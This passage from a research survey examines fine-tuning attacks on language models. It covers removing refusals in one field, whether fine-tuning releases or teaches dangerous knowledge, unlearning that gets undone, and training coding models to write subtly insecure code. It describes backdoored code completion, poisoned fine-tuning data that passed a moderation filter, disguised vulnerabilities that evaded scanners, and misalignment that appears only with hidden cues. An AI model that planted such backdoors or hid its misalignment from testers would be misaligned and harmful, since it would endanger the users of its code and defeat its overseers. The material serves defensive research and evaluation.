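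The defence that Tian and colleagues propose for fine-tuning services suggests how strong this pull can be. While the model trains on a customer's harmful data, the provider also trains it on complete refusals to eight fixed prompts and keeps the start of its responses close to the original model's. On average, this cut the success rate of harmful requests by 72 percentage points compared with undefended training, and the model refused only 2.7 percent of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. Refusals can therefore survive training on harmful answers. But the defence aims to preserve refusals in every field, including the one the customer trained on, rather than to unlock one field selectively.

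The secretly loyal models trained by Lamerton and Roger are better evidence that a trainer can break a refusal in one situation and keep it in closely related ones. Contrasting examples in training largely confined the models' encouragement of extreme acts to the intended situation.

That situation was much narrower than a field such as chemistry or hacking, though, and encouraging someone takes no expertise. Fields of harm also overlap. A request about laundering a ransom payment concerns both hacking and financial crime, so a trainer who wanted to unlock only one of them would have to decide whether to include it. The more such cases there are, the harder it becomes to unlock a whole field without also unlocking parts of related ones.

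### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would compare three copies of one model that differ only in their training data. Researchers would train the first only on examples of compliance in a single field, and the second on those examples plus refusals in several other fields. For the third, they would replace the refusals with harmless text to check whether the refusals do more than dilute the examples of compliance. They would repeat the training with different random seeds and model sizes, then grade complete answers for both compliance and correctness.

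The most informative questions would come from fields that appeared in none of the training data. If the second copy refused those questions but still complied in the opened field, the trainer would have unlocked only that field. If it complied with them too, it would have learned only to refuse a list of subjects.

The experiment can use harmless subjects because, as the Taiwan case shows, a few dozen examples can make a model avoid a subject that is safe to discuss. A team could train a model to refuse questions about chess, cookery, gardening and a dozen other harmless subjects, then try to remove one of those refusals. These refusals may be easier to separate than the ones developers instil through extensive safety training, so removing one alone would not prove that an attacker could unlock a single dangerous subject. But if the other refusals disappeared too, that would be strong evidence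 that unlocking tends to spread.

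## Does fine-tuning add dangerous knowledge or release what is there?

Removing refusals, in one field or in all of them, gives an attacker only what the model has already learned. If the dangerous knowledge is in the weights, refusals are the only barrier, and fine-tuning on a few examples can release it. If it isn't, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which takes expert data and much more training. People who worry most about refusal removal assume that the model already has most of the knowledge, while those who worry most about added capability assume that it still lacks something worth adding.

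Fine-tuning can release knowledge a model already has, which researchers call eliciting, or add new knowledge, which they call teaching. Fine-tuning a model to recite a novel it has memorised is only eliciting if the fine-tuning examples contain none of the novel's text, but most attacks are harder to classify.

### Telling eliciting from teaching

Test scores alone don't settle the matter. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can both start with a score of zero, and that training can raise the score in either case. They propose measuring how much a model has to absorb on the way to its final performance:

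$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th example just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is called the "excess description length". Suppose two models both start at a loss of 3 bits per example and end equally good, at 0.5. The first already has the skill and needs only one example to show it what to do, so its sum is 2.5 bits. The second model's loss stays at 3 for a thousand examples before it drops, which gives a sum of 2,500 bits.

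One example can have a large effect because it may only have to select among things the model can already do. If 1,024 rules seem equally plausible and the example excludes all but one, it removes ten bits of uncertainty. Teaching unrelated facts takes more examples because learning one doesn't reveal the others. If a task requires 100 such facts and each training example contains one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average for every fact to appear at least once. For 1,000 facts, it takes about 7,500.

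Donoway and colleagues offer these as simplified illustrations, not measurements of real attacks. They also warn that a model quickly learns the expected form of an answer, which can look like a sudden gain in ability. Rapid early improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

### New facts go in slowly and damage old ones

Speed of learning is more informative when researchers know beforehand which facts the model has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted thousands of trivia questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, knew the answers. They asked the model each question in ten different prompts and collected its top answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact was "highly known" if the top answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly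 known" if only the random samples were ever right. It was "unknown" if the right answer never appeared, as with 36 percent of the questions.

The team then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. With an equal mixture, performance on test questions peaked when the model had learned most of the known facts but only a small share of the unknown ones. Across the mixtures, the peak came after five to ten passes through the data. By 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set but did worse on the test questions. When every training fact was unknown, test accuracy fell from 37.5 percent at the peak to 25.8 percent, and accuracy on the facts the model had originally known best fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. When the model was trained on "maybe known" facts, overall accuracy barely changed, going from 43.6 to 43.2 percent.

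Later work supports this account. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned the question format in one or two passes and answered 93 percent of held-out questions on familiar facts. That figure fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the researchers left the new facts out, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models fine-tuned on facts about new individuals also lost knowledge from pretraining. They rapidly lost what they knew about the earlier individuals and learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old material into the training data only partly helped.

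An attacker can therefore teach a model new facts, but the model may lose some of the general knowledge that makes them useful. These experiments differ greatly from a dangerous project, though. One of Gekhman and colleagues' examples is a question about Scott McGrew's occupation, and knowing that he is a journalist doesn't depend on knowing anything else. Knowledge of biology is more connected, so a model that understands the basics well might learn an advanced technique more easily than an isolated fact. It might also work out part of the technique without being taught it.

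### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which is called unlearning. If the model regains the knowledge after training on unrelated data, the knowledge was still in the model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this principle. They collected facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years in which different twentieth-century events took place, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn them all. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning when one event happened can't teach a model when another did, so any improvement on the others must come from the weights or from better handling of the question format. To allow for format, they gave the original model the same retraining:

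$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Both accuracies refer to the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every unlearning method tested, when the team tuned the methods to preserve performance on other tasks. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because some correct answers are guesses. For example, if a model originally scored 60 percent on a test with four options, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean it scored about 53 percent after retraining. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the model would have recovered about 79 percent of its original advantage over guessing. Even so, the unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

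Fine-tuning on one subject can restore unlearned knowledge of another. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking and fine-tuned them on a small number of texts from one field, which also restored knowledge in the other. Biology papers don't teach hacking, so the training probably switched off a general suppression that covered both fields.

Other researchers have measured how much retraining the unlearning can withstand, with mixed results. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) trained unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 questions from WMDP's biology test and tested them on 255 others. No method prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates, although some slowed it at low rates. This is a less strict test of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's, because questions from the same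 benchmark can overlap, and the training may have taught some of the answers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a more durable defence for another small model, Zephyr-7B. After relearning from 60 samples, a standard unlearning method scored 0.37 on the paper's measure of how well the unlearning had held, and 0.64 with the defence added. The improvement is substantial, but a serious attacker would use far more than 60 samples.

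A good forgetting score also doesn't show what happened inside the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods by measuring how sensitive the model's loss was to each weight before and after unlearning. Methods with similar forgetting scores had changed the models in different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, a well-known method called RMU shifted this sensitivity by 7 percent for the dangerous texts and 6 percent for harmless texts from the same fields, so even a fairly well-targeted method affected related knowledge almost as much as its target. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large internal change doesn't prove the knowledge was removed either.

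### Models that never read the dangerous text

The surest way to create a model without certain knowledge is to keep that knowledge out of its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on versions of it from which they had filtered out texts on potentially dangerous biology.

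To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents, mostly scientific papers, that the makers of WMDP had assembled on hazardous biology. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8 percent of the main pretraining data. A more lenient version used a second model to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed from the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

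O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents, which matched the missing knowledge about as closely as an attacker could hope. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack through 10,000 training steps and roughly 300 million tokens. They report that defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

A milder attack in the study, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, better shows whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or releases it. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with dangerous topics, quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology. The filtered models, which had never acquired that knowledge, did not gain it, so the articles were releasing suppressed knowledge rather than adding it.

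When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a paper's abstract containing the answer, the model used it well. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences held when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant text with each question. An attacker who gives the model a search tool can therefore replace some of the missing knowledge without training the model on it. The team replies that anyone who can find the text this way could also read it themselves. That is a fair reply for simple facts, but a weaker one when a novice needs the text explained.

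Ten thousand steps is also not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and a few thousand more steps would take only a few more hours. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, and they cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making WMDP's datasets and tests. Nobody has established how well a cheaper or less expert dataset would work.

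Their models were small and had limited knowledge even without filtering. The team stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on WMDP's biology test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore relied on stricter versions of the test that remove such shortcuts. A larger model with more knowledge of general biology might reconstruct more of what the filter removed.

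Filtering also protects against only some of an attacker's possible objectives. O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained on data filtered for toxic and generally harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If so, filtering could hinder an attacker who wants a model that is better at biology, but would do little against one who wants a model to slander a politician.

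### Why halving the biology data changed so little

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to suggest the opposite. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Its closed model o4-mini did not have the same cut, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better in biology. After they gave both models the same anti-refusal training, the models scored similarly on biology and general tests.

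This compares two finished products that may differ in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the data. It also tests a much weaker measure than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove every document on the subject. If a fact appears in 100 documents and a developer removes half of them, the model still trains on the other 50. The two results are compatible if a model needs only a moderate number of exposures to learn a fact and further copies add little.

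Wallace and colleagues also conclude that if less biology in pretraining made no visible difference, an attacker who puts more biology back may not gain much quickly either. That is plausible for material the model has already seen in some form, but it doesn't follow for documents the filter removed completely.

For a typical open-weight model trained on broadly unfiltered text, the evidence suggests that a cheap attack mainly releases knowledge the model already has rather than teaching it something new. Teaching is most plausible where developers have removed a subject thoroughly, or where the knowledge is so specialised that little of it was ever online. But the two effects are not always easy to separate. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training open models on harmless material from a nearby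 field closed about 40 percent of the gap in harmful capability between them and an unrestricted frontier model.

### When a knowledge test and a refusal test disagree

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and the format affects what they measure. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B WMDP's questions on biology, chemistry and hacking in two formats. In one, the models saw four options and had to reply with a single letter. In the other, they saw no options and answered in their own words.

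The models sometimes refused questions in the open format but almost never refused to pick a letter when the questions were multiple choice. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in the open format as on questions they never refused. The models therefore contained many answers that they refused to write out. Even in the open format, Llama refused only about 10 percent of the time and Qwen about 1 percent, because most WMDP questions read like ordinary science or computing.

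Llama usually refused 154 questions in the open format but answered them correctly as multiple choice, mostly because the multiple-choice prompt told it to reply with one letter. When the prompt showed the options without that instruction, Llama gave a probability of about 0.5 to "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals. Adding the instruction lowered that probability to about 0.05.

The choice of letter emerged abruptly in the middle layers, while in the open format the tendency to refuse built up gradually over many layers. The team disabled the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the choice of letter. In Llama, the probability of the right letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. In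 Qwen, refusals did not return. The Llama result is evidence that choosing a letter interferes with refusing, but the effect explains only a small part of the difference between the formats.

Open questions and multiple-choice tests can disagree without either being wrong, because a model may know an answer and refuse to give it. gpt-oss did this when it scored 0.0 on long questions about biological threats. If fine-tuning raises the score on open questions but leaves multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, it has probably released knowledge the model already had. Dombrowski and colleagues saw this pattern when they removed the safeguards from Llama-3. If multiple-choice accuracy rises too, the model may have learned something new.

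The model may instead have recovered knowledge it had been trained to suppress. Unlearning also lowers multiple-choice scores, so forcing the model to pick a letter can distinguish refusal from ignorance but not suppression from ignorance. Retraining on independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did, is a better test for suppression. A thorough evaluation needs open questions, multiple-choice questions and retraining.

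### What data each objective needs

The next table compares the training data used for refusal removal, selective unlocking, capability uplift and slanted or deceptive answers. It lists the amounts researchers or companies used, which may be well above the minimum needed.

| Objective | Kind of data | Rough amount | Expertise needed | Do single items look harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | Harmful requests with answers, or harmless examples that train obedience | 10 examples | Very little | Yes for harmful requests; no for obedience examples |
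| Unlocking a group of topics | Frank answers on those topics; keeping other refusals probably also needs examples of refusal | 40,000 prompts for R1 1776; no established figure for a dangerous field | Knowledge of the topics and of where to draw the line | Depends on the topics |
| Capability uplift in biology | Specialist questions, laboratory procedures and practice with a search tool | Several datasets, with a computing budget of up to seven figures in dollars | High | Often not, since much of it is ordinary science |
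| Capability uplift in hacking | Practice challenges that a program can score | 264 challenges, with the same budget | High | Often not, since students use similar exercises |
| Slant on one politician | Hostile answers among ordinary examples | 30 hostile answers among about 2,300 examples | Little, since a model can write them | They look opinionated |
| Slant across politics | One-sided answers on a single subject | 100 to 1,000 answers | Little, since a model can write them | They look opinionated |
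| False medical advice | Real patient notes with altered recommendations | 1,000 notes | Enough medicine to give plausible reasons | GPT-4 rarely recognised them |
| Loyalty in a particular situation | Loyal conversations and similar ones without the loyal behaviour | About 60,000 conversations | Considerable skill in designing contrasts | The loyal ones do, if they encourage violence |

The attacks can't be ranked by difficulty from their numbers of examples, because what counts as an example differs between attacks. In the obedience attack, it is a short exchange that anyone could write. In hacking, it is a challenge that a model can attempt many times, learning from each attempt. The biology papers used against the filtered models averaged about 6,000 tokens each, and training used each paper twice. Some totals also include examples that don't teach the target behaviour, such as the ordinary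 ones mixed in with the hostile answers and the contrasting ones that kept the situational loyalty to its intended situations.

Each experiment also used its own standard of success, such as compliance in the ten-example attack and solved challenges in the hacking experiment. A better measure of difficulty would compare how much expert time and computing power, and how many failed attempts, it took to reach a stated level of performance, but none of these studies reports all three.

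## Can a coding model be trained to write insecure code unnoticed?

Coding models learn from public repositories, which contain both safe and unsafe ways of doing most things, so an attacker who wants insecure code only has to train the model to make the unsafe way more likely. It is harder to hide the change from people who use the code and from anyone who tests the model before it is used.

### Code that works and is still unsafe

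A subtly vulnerable suggestion runs, gives the right results and passes ordinary tests, but has a weakness that security specialists know well. The textbook example is a database query. Suppose a website looks up customers by the name that a visitor types into a form. A programmer can write the query in two ways:

```
# Joining strings
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

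# Using parameters
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both return Alice's record when a visitor types "Alice". In the first version, the database receives a single string in which the visitor's text looks just like the programmer's. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by database commands can therefore change the query, for example to return every customer. In the second version, the database receives the name separately and treats it only as a name. Both versions would pass a test that looked up only ordinary names.

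Programmers write insecure code without any attacker's help, and so do models that nobody has tampered with. *The Language of Security* (2026) cites a finding that nearly 40 percent of the code from GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, had security weaknesses. These ordinary flaws help an attacker, because one flawed suggestion is not evidence of tampering.

### From autocompletion to chat models

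Research on this objective predates chat assistants. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked two models that complete a line of code as a programmer types. They considered an attacker who fine-tunes the model directly and a weaker one who can only add files to the public code that someone else uses to train it. One aim was to make the models suggest ECB, an outdated encryption mode. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks have identical encrypted forms, which reveals patterns in the original data. A program that uses ECB still encrypts and decrypts correctly.

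Direct fine-tuning raised the models' confidence in the attacker's choice from 0–20 percent to 30–100 percent in almost all cases. The attack could also target a specific victim. In one test, the probability that ECB was the model's top suggestion rose from 0 to 73 percent in the targeted repository, but ECB almost never came first in others. A tester who didn't work on that repository would have seen normal suggestions. The defences that Schuster and colleagues tried were largely ineffective.

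Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, gave the attacker control of only 0.2 percent of the fine-tuning data. They compared a plain attack, in which the insecure code is visible in the training files, with two that conceal it. For a model with 350 million parameters, they counted how many new prompts led to at least one insecure suggestion in ten:

| Attack | Prompts with an insecure suggestion in ten tries | In fifty tries |
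|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.88% | 56.88% |
| Concealed | 41.25% | 54.58% |
| Concealed, with part of the insecure code left out | 20.42% | 38.54% |

For one of the four vulnerabilities, an existing scanner rule found every training file used in the plain attack. Ordinary scanners miss the concealed versions, but the best-hidden attack was also about half as successful over ten tries. These success rates count a prompt if any of its ten suggestions is insecure, so they overstate the risk to a developer who sees one suggestion at a time. If about 20 percent of prompts produce at least one insecure suggestion in ten, as few as 2 percent of all suggestions could be insecure.

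Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, assumed a more careful victim, who scans both the training data and the code the model writes. The attacker again controlled only some public files. In one setting, with fifty suggestions per prompt, the attack succeeded on 38 to 41 percent of prompts, counting only insecure code that evaded the targeted detectors. The same detectors caught the output of all three earlier attacks. The altered models did as well as a cleanly trained one on HumanEval, the programming test on which some of Kabir and Tiganj's models' scores had collapsed.

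In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues used the fine-tuning API to train GPT-4 to alter web addresses in code rather than write flawed code. They trained it on 35 answers containing code in which every web address had been changed to lead to a different site. OpenAI's moderation filter accepted the data. When they tested the model by hand with four questions, it gave the altered address in three answers. Four questions are too few to establish a rate, but the experiment suggests that a few dozen examples may be enough to train this behavior. Anyone who ran the code would download whatever the attacker had put at that address. Pelrine and colleagues thought that people who copy and paste code could easily overlook the change, but they did not test this.

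### A side effect that may expose the attacker

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code can have a conspicuous side effect, which they named emergent misalignment. As described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned models to answer ordinary Python requests with insecure code, although no user had asked for it and the answers gave no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

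How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team reported a rate of 20 percent on eight questions, which it had picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein's replication used 6,000 code examples, including 600 held back for validation.

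Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other had the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. In the original tests, neither control made models broadly misaligned. Since the second control used the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the effect. They suggest that the request matters because it gives an innocent reason for the answer. Without that reason, the assistant is betraying a user who wanted working code, and models trained on such examples may have learned to betray people more generally.

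If so, an attacker with a narrow aim may reveal the attack by accident. If 6 percent of answers were misaligned, and the answers were independent, a tester who asked 50 such questions would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. The tester wouldn't need to read any code or guess which flaw the attacker had chosen. Switching to the teaching data wouldn't help the attacker, because a model that writes insecure code only on request wouldn't harm people who ask for ordinary code.

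### When the side effect is weak or hidden

Later work suggests this is a poor safeguard. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They had every copy complete 240 neutral sentences, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

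The copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code scored 2.38 points below the copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both of two training runs, and three more showed it in one. All the models that showed it consistently had more than roughly 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that alignment fell after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. But size can't fully explain the effect, because one of the strongest original results came from a 32-billion-parameter model. Many people run models smaller than that, and a tester will probably see no effect in them.

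The side effect also tends to come late. Where it appeared, the models had acquired on average 93 percent of their skill at writing insecure code before their alignment dropped measurably. Schreiber and Goldstein see this delay as helpful to honest developers, who can stop training before the damage. It also makes insecure coding harder for testers to detect, because a model can write insecure code reliably and still answer everything else normally.

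Measuring truthfulness as well as general alignment would help somewhat, because a tester who measured only one would miss some affected models. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 of Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs and general alignment in seven, but only five runs showed both. Any fine-tuning can lower alignment a little, so the study compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, which someone who downloads a single suspicious model would not have.

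Bad medical advice produces a much stronger signal. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless advice to patients, all 12 became misaligned on the same sentences, and much earlier in training. This is partly because the sentences are about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training. Code is further from these subjects, so an attacker who chooses insecure code has a better chance of leaving no detectable sign in general conversation.

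Dubiński and colleagues found a further problem, which is that the misalignment can be present but appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and asked the resulting models the original eight questions twice. The first time, they asked them plainly. The second time, they added a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string:

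| Model | Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, the rest chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| | 90% insecure code, the rest chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| | Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, the rest chat | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| | 90% insecure code, the rest chat | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
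| | Insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |

Even when chat made up only a tenth of the data, almost none of the misalignment showed up in answers to plain questions. The teaching result also shows that the original control looked clean because its test questions didn't mention a class. GPT-4o was less affected, with 0.3 percent of its answers misaligned under the same cue. Later training on harmless chat cut the rate to 0.41 percent even with a cue, so it reduced the misalignment as well as hiding it. At that rate, a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing a misaligned one.

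Someone testing a coding model can guess that code-like prompts are worth trying, but in other cases the cue is less obvious. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness.

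These figures count misaligned answers to general questions, not insecure programs, so they don't show how useful the diluted models would still be to an attacker. The original dataset is also cruder than a careful attacker would want, because its answers are insecure whatever the task. The attacker described by Schuster and colleagues wanted one bad choice in one company's code. A change that narrow might well produce no broader misbehaviour, but none of these experiments tested this.

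### Flaws that vary with the topic of the prompt

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, presents evidence that DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model, writes less secure code when a prompt mentions certain political subjects. CrowdStrike ran the model directly from its published weights to exclude any filtering by DeepSeek's own service. The company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a system prompt describing the customer, such as a bank or a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The model answered every prompt five times, giving 30,250 answers.

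When the prompts contained no added details, 19 percent of R1's answers were vulnerable. This rate was not unusually high, since Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gives 16 percent for one of the Western open models in the comparison. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, often after drawing up a detailed plan in its reasoning.

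An ordinary user would not notice a change of eight points. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many answers a tester needs:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of vulnerable code without and with the political detail, and $n$ is the number of independent answers needed under each condition. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With rates of 0.19 and 0.272, $n$ is about 410. CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each version of the system prompt, so its estimate for any single version is fairly uncertain. With 121 versions, about six would look significant by chance if none of the details mattered. But chance would not explain why the worst results cluster around subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

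The grading adds some uncertainty because another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. Its judgments matched a human's in 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers, so its error rate of about 9 percent is close to the size of the effect. Errors that occur equally often regardless of topic would shrink the measured difference rather than create one, but the result would be less reliable if a mention of Tibet also affected the judge.

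In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, using several of the sensitive terms at once. The site worked, but it had no login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws in every version. When it then asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were much less serious.

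CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to treat some subjects negatively. CrowdStrike suggests that this negative treatment then spread to coding, as a form of emergent misalignment. A simpler possibility is that the training discouraged R1 from helping these groups, which makes its code worse even when it doesn't refuse.

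The pattern also makes little sense as sabotage. Schuster and colleagues' untargeted attack raised the probability that ECB was the top suggestion from 0 to 100 percent in a much weaker model. An attacker who wanted to harm Tibetan companies could presumably do better than 27 percent, and wouldn't want the model to draw attention by refusing. But a small increase is easy to deny, so the size of the effect can't rule out intent.

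Testing R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of the same model, could help identify the cause. If it wrote equally secure code for every customer, that would suggest R1's political training caused the difference. Determining what DeepSeek intended would still require evidence from the training data or from people who worked on the model.

Irrelevant details don't affect security in every setting. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models demographic descriptions of the user along with coding problems. A scanner flagged 40 security issues, all minor, in fewer than 0.2 percent of the outputs, which is too few to compare groups of users. The gap between this rate and CrowdStrike's 19 percent probably comes from the methods, since CrowdStrike chose tasks in which security matters and looked for flaws with a language model rather than a scanner. A low count of vulnerabilities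 is weak evidence that a model writes secure code unless the tasks gave it an opportunity to write insecure code.

### What developers and scanners catch

Yan and colleagues asked ten programmers to complete a small web application with help from the altered model. The participants had an average of 5.7 years' experience, and six had a background in security. Nine accepted at least one of two insecure pieces of code, mostly by copying it without a close look. The tenth changed the suggestions, but only out of a general distrust of the quality of code from such tools. Participants were just as uncritical of the clean model, so the results are better evidence of people's habits than of how well the attack was disguised. They were also working on a laboratory exercise, where a security flaw would have had no consequences for them.

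*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) reports that developers who understood common vulnerabilities, and knew that coding tools sometimes suggest insecure code, tended to review suggestions more carefully. But one participant accepted a fixed encryption key after running short of time and getting errors while trying to generate a random one. A fixed key lets anyone who reads the program decrypt its data. The study's time pressure was mild compared with a product deadline.

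Attackers can also deliver tampered code without fine-tuning a model. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) studied 21 people who solved programming tasks with ChatGPT while the researchers interfered through its custom instructions or a malicious browser plug-in. An attacker who can access one person's settings or browser doesn't need to alter the model. Fine-tuning makes more sense for reaching many users at once, or people whose computers the attacker can't access.

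Automatic scanners do well against undisguised insecure code, as they did with the plain attack in *TrojanPuzzle*. Yan and colleagues then disguised 15 kinds of vulnerability. Three scanners that the attacker had used to test the disguises missed every sample. CodeQL, which the attacker had not tested against, caught 38 percent of the samples for one vulnerability and smaller shares for six others, but none for the other eight. Using a scanner the attacker didn't expect therefore helps a defender, but not enough to rely on.

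Language models were no better as reviewers at the time. In a separate set of 30 disguised vulnerabilities, GPT-4 raised no relevant alarm for 27, Llama-3 70B for 29 and Gemini Advanced for 25. GPT-4's few successes came from objecting to two programming features that the disguised code used. It also flagged 33 of 40 harmless samples with the same features, and developers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that raises so many false alarms.

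These results date from 2024 and probably understate what a current model would find. Claude Mythos Preview's reported success at finding unknown vulnerabilities suggests that the best reviewers are now far better. A fair test would also need a stronger attacker, because Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 to disguise the code. Tools that search for known bad patterns can also miss some problems. The flaw in CrowdStrike's Uyghur website was a missing login check, so there was no bad line to find, and Pelrine and colleagues' altered address was in otherwise correct code.

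There is less evidence about coding agents, which edit many files and run programs with little supervision. In the studies of programmers, people saw each suggestion and decided whether to use it. Someone who asks an agent to build a whole feature may read only a summary and check that the feature works, and a subtly vulnerable program would pass that check. But an agent can also run several scanners after every change and send the code to a different model for review, which few people would do by hand. The review helps only if the reviewer is independent, because an altered model that writes the code, the tests and the review may approve its own flaws.

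CrowdStrike advises companies to test an agent in the environment where they plan to use it rather than rely on general benchmarks. Such testing is especially useful against a targeted attack. Schuster and colleagues' model ranked the insecure option first in one repository and almost never in others, so the company that owned that repository was in the best position to notice.

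## Do fraud, impersonation and persuasion need fine-tuning?

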